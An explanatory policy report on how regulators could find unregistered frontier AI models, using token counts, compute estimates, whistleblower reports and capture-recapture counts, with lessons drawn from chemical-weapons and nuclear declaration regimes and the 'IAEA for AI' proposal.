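Some developers test new models in public under a code name, for example on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. In late April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there with no developer's name. Users noticed that it seemed to divide text into tokens as OpenAI's models did, and its answers named OpenAI as its developer. Two more models with similar names followed in May, and many people guessed that they were GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. On 13 May OpenAI confirmed that one of them was GPT-4o,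 which it launched that day.

An investigator can start by asking the model who made it, but the answer is weak evidence. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, perhaps because it was trained on text that ChatGPT had written. Token counts are better evidence. API resellers usually charge by the token, so an investigator can send chosen passages, check how many tokens are billed for each, and compare the counts with those of known models. Finally, the investigator can compare the model's answers with those of models it may be related to, as in the provenance tests for derivatives.

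These guesses have no reliable error range. A developer's first model may have no related models to compare it with, and if the developer uses another company's method of splitting text into tokens, the token counts could point to the wrong developer.

It is simpler for officials to ask the website or reseller offering the model who supplied it. They may need that business's cooperation, because the AI Office's power under Article 91 to demand documents applies to model providers. They should check their own records first, because a developer can notify the Commission in confidence and still test the model publicly under a code name. Using a code name is therefore not evidence that the developer has broken the law.

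### Purchases, job advertisements and accounts

Large training runs need chips, buildings and specialists, all of which leave records. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had openly described a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before DeepSeek became famous. Each has a peak speed of about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the cluster could do the following amount of work in 90 days:

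$$10^4 \times (3.1 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 9.6 \times 10^{24}$$

An outsider could therefore have worked out that a hedge fund could train a model near the EU's threshold, but would have been wrong about the models that followed. DeepSeek-V2 used about a tenth of that compute and V3 about a third, and DeepSeek trained V3 on newer H800 chips that weren't part of that cluster. Purchase records show only what a company could train, and it may use most of its chips to serve customers instead.

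Officials can use companies' financial disclosures to decide whom to question. When the cloud company CoreWeave prepared to sell shares in 2025, it had to disclose that Microsoft had provided 62 per cent of its revenue the year before. A regulator seeing such a disclosure could ask what the customer was running. But a private company that owns its computers may not publish any similar information.

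Job advertisements are even weaker evidence. A company advertising for engineers to manage a training run on 10,000 chips probably plans one, but it may not have started the run and may never finish it. Technical papers are more useful because they sometimes state how much compute was used. For example, the American company Inflection reported 10^25 FLOP when it announced Inflection-2.

### Reports from employees

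An employee can tell officials about a model that has no users, web page or code name outside the company. A few details may be enough to estimate its training compute. Suppose an engineer reports that a model trained for 60 days on 8,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, that comes to

$$8{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (60 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{25}$$

If the chips ran at 30 to 50 per cent of their peak speed, which is typical for large training runs, the training took between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations. That whole range is above the EU's threshold. If the engineer was right about the chips and the dates, the report would be stronger evidence than most estimates from test scores.

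The AI Office opened a channel for whistleblower reports at the end of November 2025, eight months before its enforcement powers began. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous, and officials can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning their identity. The separate complaints tool requires a name and contact details, according to the Commission, so it is unsuitable for employees who want to stay anonymous.

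Legal protection against retaliation applies only from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Before then, anyone who wrote to the AI Office had to rely mainly on anonymity, which is hard to keep when only a dozen people know about a model.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and to send them monthly updates on any investigation. Kwon and Casper point out that the law's protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who notices a huge training run while maintaining the machines may not qualify.

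No employee's report of an unregistered model seems to have become public, so we can't judge how often such reports are right. Employees may not know which laws apply or whether the company has already notified the authorities. They also risk their careers by reporting. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's staff agreements discouraged people from going to regulators.

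### If developers changed their hardware

Estimates based on chips and running time assume a conventional data centre, and would fail for neuromorphic or analogue machines with no peak speed in FLOP. Purchase records would also be less useful to officials, since people outside the company might not know how much training an unfamiliar chip could do. If a developer spread the training run over many small sites, there might be no single large purchase to notice.

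The test-score method would also stop giving reliable compute estimates, because Epoch AI fitted its curves to models trained on ordinary chips. The scores would still be useful, because a model that matched the best available models would deserve attention however its developer had trained it.

New hardware would make little difference to tests that compare models' answers. It would make an employee's count of the chips much less useful, but the employee could still report that the model existed, what it could do and who was using it.

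### Estimating how many models both lists miss

Officials who have a register and an independent catalogue can estimate how many models are missing from both. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch and mark some, return them to the lake, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a register contains 40 models and an outside catalogue contains 30, with 24 on both. (These figures are invented.) The register includes 24 of the catalogue's 30 models, or 80 per cent. If the catalogue is a fair sample, the register should also include about 80 per cent of all models, so the total is

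$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50$$

About ten models are therefore unregistered. Six of them are in the catalogue, and the other four or so are on neither list. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimated total of about 50 models by about five either way, although the total can't be below 46, the number of different models on the two lists.

The method assumes that a model's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. That is unlikely here, because famous companies tend to have lawyers who register their models and also attract the attention of people who compile catalogues. Suppose there are really 85 models, of which 45 are well publicised and 40 are obscure:

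| | Number of models | On the register | In the catalogue | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well publicised | 45 | 38 | 28 | About 24 |
| Obscure | 40 | 2 | 2 | About 0 |
| Total | 85 | 40 | 30 | About 24 |

The totals for both lists are the same as before, so the formula still gives 50. But 45 models are unregistered, not ten. The estimate is fairly accurate for well-publicised models but misses nearly all the obscure ones. A model unknown outside its company can't appear in the catalogue, so this method can't count in-house models at all.

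Other errors can make the estimate too high. If the register used code names and officials failed to recognise three of the 24 matches, the formula would give 57. A catalogue can also include models that don't belong, as the estimate for Qwen2.5 72B shows. If three of the six unmatched models were below the threshold, the correct estimate would be 45. Officials would also have to decide whether several versions of a model count as one entry, and apply the same rule to both lists.

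A third list would help, especially one compiled from a different source, such as cloud companies' customer records. If it contained many models missing from both other lists, officials would know that the first estimate was too low.

The AI Office could try this calculation privately, since it can see the notifications. It would need a newer catalogue than Epoch AI's count, because nearly all of the 33 models in that count date from before August 2025. Their providers have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing notification would not yet show that a provider had broken the rules.

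### From suspicion to proof

Officials need much less evidence to question a developer than to fine one. An estimate from test scores, a large purchase of chips or a credible anonymous report should be enough. Under Article 91, a formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq.

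To prove that a developer should have notified the Commission, officials would want the parameter count and training data, or the chip-hours from the developer's logs or a cloud company's invoices. They would also need to show when the developer knew that the model would cross the threshold, because the two-week deadline runs from that date. An internal budget or a reservation for machines could be evidence of when the developer knew. For New York's register, the state would need evidence of the company's revenue, its connection to the state, and a training run above 10^26 operations.

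If officials can't prove how much compute was used to train a model, the Commission can still designate it based on its capabilities, though that wouldn't prove that the developer had broken the duty to notify.

All of this requires an initial reason for suspicion. A private company could train a model in its own data centre, use it only for research and never write a system card, because it never releases anything. If the model caused no accidents and no employee came forward, officials would probably not find it. They might know that the company had thousands of chips, but those chips have many legitimate uses.

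Officials can also lose track of an in-house model they already know about. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March its abilities may be very different, even if no single change was large enough to report under the company's own criteria. The company might mention the difference in its next quarterly summary to California or New York, but it wouldn't have to include the test data officials would need to check it.

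## Chemical and nuclear declarations as precedents

International inspectors have decades of experience looking for chemical weapons and nuclear material that governments did not declare. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its 193 member states to declare and destroy their chemical weapons, and to declare the factories that handle certain chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects it. Governments have deceived both agencies, in some cases for more than ten years. How these deceptions were discovered is some of the best evidence on whether a register of AI models could help uncover a hidden one.

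### What chemical companies declare

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol is a solvent in some inks and can be turned into mustard gas. The Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules (OPCW, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 2025). Schedule 1 covers agents with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that companies don't make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that they do. Large plants making other organic chemicals must also be declared, because a company might be able to adapt them to weapons production.

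The table combines thresholds from the treaty's verification annex with figures for 2024 from OPCW (2025). The last column is the number of sites divided by the number of inspections.

| Category | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average gap at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, for a medical or research laboratory | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
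| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |

Another 430 sites were large enough to declare but too small to inspect, which brought the total to 5,502 in 80 countries.

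Companies report to an office of their own government, which passes the information to the OPCW. In Britain this office is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero and also handles inspections and licences, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. States declare the past year's activities each spring and most of their plans for the next year in the autumn. Importing and exporting countries both report their trade in scheduled chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the two accounts of the same shipment.

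Compliance is decent but far from perfect. By the end of May 2025, 83 states had declared their activities for 2024, and 69 of them had sent at least part of the declaration on time (OPCW (2025)). A few sent a "nil declaration", which states that they had nothing to declare. A state that files one to hide something has to lie in writing, and the quarterly confirmations in the draft US rule would have the same effect.

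### Inspections and business secrets

In a routine inspection, a team visits a declared site at short notice, compares the plant and its records with the declaration, and looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. It can also take samples, though inspectors did so at only six industrial sites in 2024. Inspectors recorded no "uncertainty" about compliance in that year's 200 industry inspections, but they found issues that needed further attention in 11 and recommended adding information to the declaration in 108. Mistakes in declarations also led inspectors to another three plants that turned out not to be subject to inspection. Honest registrants evidently still make many mistakes after more than 25 years of practice.

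Routine inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention choose sites from the declared list, so they will never visit a factory that a state has left off it. To have an undeclared site inspected, any member state can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, which can't refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. No state has ever requested one. A government that did would have to reveal some of what it knew, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

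The treaty protects business secrets partly by requiring less detail. A company making a Schedule 3 chemical reports its output as a range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so inspectors can judge whether the plant matters without the company revealing how well it is selling. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. The OPCW also classifies the information it receives. One of the eight states that declared chemical weapons asked for its name to be "highly protected", and the organisation's public reports still call it "a State Party", although inspectors have verified the destruction of its stockpile. An AI regulator could use the same methods, for example by letting developers report training compute as a range.

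### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything it had declared.

The list was incomplete. From 2014 a special team compared Syria's documents with each other, interviewed officials, took samples and raised 26 issues. In response, Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research sites, work on six more chemical warfare agents and a large number of munitions. Only seven of the 26 issues had been resolved by the end of 2024.

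A chemical trace can prove that a declaration is wrong, but somebody still has to explain what is missing. In November 2018, inspectors at a research centre in Barzah, a district of Damascus, detected a Schedule 2 chemical in one of the samples and couldn't account for it. They were still asking about it in November 2024, and Syrian officials had given them no new technical information.

The OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, but this didn't produce a complete declaration either. The fall of President Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024 changed matters. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved. With the new government's help, inspectors visited more than 20 of them, interviewed former weapons experts and collected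 dozens of boxes of documents. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. In May 2026, more than 12 years after Syria's first declaration, a team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports the foreign minister's statement that the new government added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to the declaration in June. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs. They were unfilled, as Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* points out, so verifying their destruction revealed little about any missing chemicals.

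Inspectors are still searching Syria, and in early November they identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, the Syrian state news agency SANA reported. By then the OPCW had issued 157 monthly reports on the country, according to the catalogue in Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. Some evidence has disappeared in the meantime, including 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he didn't expect the declaration ever to be 100 per cent accurate.

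### Balancing the books for nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have a tool that chemical inspectors mostly lack. Plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce and valuable, and a plant can weigh and measure them, so the operator keeps accounts much as a bank does. At the end of each period, it takes stock and calculates the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

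Suppose a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel starts the year with 500 kilograms. It produces 8,000, which count as receipts, ships 7,900 and has 560 left:

$$500 + 8{,}000 - 7{,}900 - 560 = 40 \text{ kg}$$

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms and can't account for 40 is short by five times that amount. But if its measurements have an uncertainty of about 1 per cent, which is normal for such a plant, the total could be off by 80 kilograms, and the 40 may not be missing at all. Inspectors therefore also calculate the plant's material balance more often, put seals on containers, install cameras and measure samples themselves.

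The accounts can show that declared material has gone missing if the amount is large enough, but they can't reveal a second stock that was never recorded.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and throughout the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel it had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, and found it in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Part of it was in buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. A defector helped to reveal the enrichment work, and captured documents showed that it was meant for a weapon.

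The IAEA had formal authority to ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it did not try to use it until 1993, after samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused. The agency's members concluded that inspectors needed to know about more than nuclear material, and in 1997 they approved a model Additional Protocol, which over 140 countries have since brought into force.

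A country with an Additional Protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its factories for items such as centrifuge parts, and its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if that research uses no nuclear material. It must also report exports of specialised equipment and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site, and can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. The idea is that a hidden enrichment plant needs parts, engineers and buildings, so a state would have to falsify many connected declarations to conceal them all.

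### Natanz and South Korea

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. Independent analysts found the site in commercial satellite images and identified it as a probable centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003. Their wipe samples from Natanz and from a workshop in Tehran contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which didn't fit Iran's account. That October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with nuclear material at the workshop. The samples were therefore good evidence that Iran had left something out, but much of the highly enriched uranium seems to have arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan, and inspectors could easily have concluded that Iran had made it.

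Iran may not have broken the rules by building its Natanz enrichment plant in secret, because its arrangement with the IAEA at the time required it to submit a plant's design only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Its clear breaches concerned undeclared material and experiments. AI laws that require notice only when a model goes on sale similarly allow a developer to build a model without telling regulators.

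South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. While preparing the wider declaration it required, officials told the IAEA that scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers in 2000. They also acknowledged that scientists had separated a small quantity of plutonium in 1982. The IAEA was already asking questions because samples from a former research reactor site in Seoul had contained traces of plutonium. The amounts in both experiments were far too small for a weapon, and the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the country to the Security Council. South Korea wanted to comply, so it had to ask its laboratories broader questions than before, and old experiments turned up. The same questions would have achieved little with a government prepared to lie, though they would have given inspectors more statements to check.

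### A domestic register with background checks

The US Federal Select Agent Program, a domestic precedent, keeps a register of organisations that handle dangerous germs and toxins, such as anthrax. According to McKernon and colleagues, each organisation must disclose a responsible contact, which agents it handles, who has access to them and how it secures them. Officials inspect the sites and run background checks on key people.

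The list of people would be worth copying for AI. If a developer had to name everyone with access to the weights of its most capable models, officials would know whom to interview, and a model with no list of names would stand out in an audit. But a register can miss even physical objects. In 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold-storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s that nobody had recorded.

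### Model weights and nuclear material compared

Stealing plutonium reduces the amount left at the plant, so the theft shows up as a shortfall in the plant's accounts. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, and the copy is just as good, so an inventory cannot reveal how many copies exist. A developer could open its servers to inspectors and show them every model on the register, even if it had already given a copy of one to somebody else.

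It is possible to draw up a balance for the computation. A data centre's chips can do a limited amount of work, and its operator could account for that work in the same way as for plutonium, with so much for training, so much for serving customers and so much idle time. Take a centre with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days:

$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}$$

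The EU's threshold of 10^25 is 3.2 per cent of the centre's computation, so if the records left that share unexplained, the gap could hide a model that its developer should have notified. The plutonium plant has the same difficulty with its 1 per cent, but inspectors there can weigh the stock again. Because computation can't be measured after it has happened, inspectors at the centre would have to trust the logs or put monitoring devices on the machines. With such devices, the regime would be tracking chips, which a duty on developers was supposed to avoid.

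AI inspectors would also have no physical residue to test. Chemical agents can leave breakdown products in soil for years, and uranium particles cling to walls even after redecoration, whereas a deleted file may leave nothing on the disk. The nearest equivalent to a wipe sample is the provenance test, but it needs a model that inspectors can query. A secret training run does leave electricity bills, invoices, messages between engineers and, most importantly, the engineers who worked on it. A law could add to this evidence by requiring developers to keep training logs for ten years. Developers could forge the logs, but the forgeries would have to match the cloud company's invoices and the memories of everyone involved.

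Chemical lists go out of date, and compute thresholds are likely to need revision much more often. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, a year after an attack with one of them in Salisbury, England. The Convention had always banned their use as weapons, because it prohibits any toxic chemical intended for that purpose, but they were not on the lists that governed declarations.

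Other differences make the AI regulator's work easier. The OPCW has more than 5,000 sites to watch, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. If there were ten such companies, 200 inspections a year would allow 20 visits to each. Unlike states that make nerve gas, most of these companies also sell their products publicly, so officials can see at least some of their models by opening an account.

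The most important difference may be that treaty inspectors need the cooperation of a government that may itself be deceiving them. Syria was able to stall them for a decade. An AI company has to deal with its own government, which can obtain search warrants, question employees under oath and prosecute executives for lying. These powers don't help if the government is helping to conceal the model, as it might with a military one.

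### The case for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, with powers to inspect them and require audits. The idea has since become a standard proposal, and Belfield (2024) develops it in some detail in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

His argument depends on the fact that training frontier models takes enormous data centres and advanced chips, which are hard to hide and easy to count. The supply chain is also more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive item on the main list of nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Regulators could therefore concentrate on 5 to 10 very large companies.

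Countries would first require companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, report on their security, let auditors see how their data centres used their chips, and share their safety tests. Auditors might send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unreported run. An International AI Agency would then check that each country enforced such rules. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI. Countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced chips.

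That import rule gives governments a practical reason to join. The chemical treaty provides a weaker one by limiting trade with non-members. The rule also shows that Belfield's version is a system for controlling chips, with notices about models attached. He acknowledges that the proposals would be much less compelling if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers could spread training over many places. Both algorithms and decentralised training have advanced since he wrote.

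Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, of the London think tank Chatham House, take the opposite view in a 2023 article, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. The most obvious objection to copying nuclear governance is that nuclear safeguards track a material, and AI has no equivalent once training is over. Someone who obtains the finished weights needs far fewer chips to run the model than its developer needed to train it. A supporter could answer that stopping a dangerous training run before it starts is worth a lot even if nobody can track the copies afterwards. The agency would then control the making of models and leave their spread to others, a narrower role than the name suggests.

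The political objection is harder to answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections of all its members except the five recognised nuclear powers, which accept inspections only where they choose to. Those five include the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, so an AI agency that exempted them would miss most of the models it was meant to inspect. A good precedent would not be nearly enough to persuade the two countries to accept foreign inspectors in their leading laboratories.

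### What exposed the hidden programmes

| Case | What raised suspicion | What confirmed it | How long it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A war, then a defector | Inspections with wide powers, captured documents | About ten years |
| Iran | An opposition group's announcement | Satellite images, visits, wipe samples | About 17 years for the enrichment programme |
| South Korea | Samples, then a wider declaration | The government's own account, further inspections | 4 years and 22 years for the two experiments |
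| Syria | Contradictions in its papers, samples | A new government that opened sites and archives | Over 12 years after its declaration, for the munitions found in 2026 |

Routine checks of the declared stock did not expose the main omission in any of these four cases. Information from defectors, exiles, officials reviewing their own files or weapons experts whose government had fallen mattered in each one. Sampling was most useful for testing an account that inspectors already doubted.

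An AI register could copy the wider declaration almost unchanged, though not the sampling or the material balance. Besides finished models, a developer would list planned training runs, large computing clusters, models used by its own staff and major research projects on new training methods. It would sign a nil declaration if it had nothing to list. Cloud companies would separately report their largest customers, so that officials could compare two accounts of the same training run, as the OPCW can with chemical shipments.

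Officials would also need the right to follow up a tip at a site that is not on the register, including access to computer logs and interviews with engineers. The history of challenge inspections suggests that the regulator should be able to decide to do this without waiting for an accusation from another company or government. The regulator would have to use the power occasionally, on fairly ordinary suspicions, because the IAEA left its right to special inspections unused for so long that its first real attempt to use it became an international crisis.

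South Korea came forward with a late correction and faced little penalty, which probably encouraged other governments to be candid. Syria was also able to correct its declaration repeatedly, but it generally did so after inspectors had found a gap. A register of AI models could forgive omissions that a developer reports before officials ask about them, and fine those it admits only afterwards.
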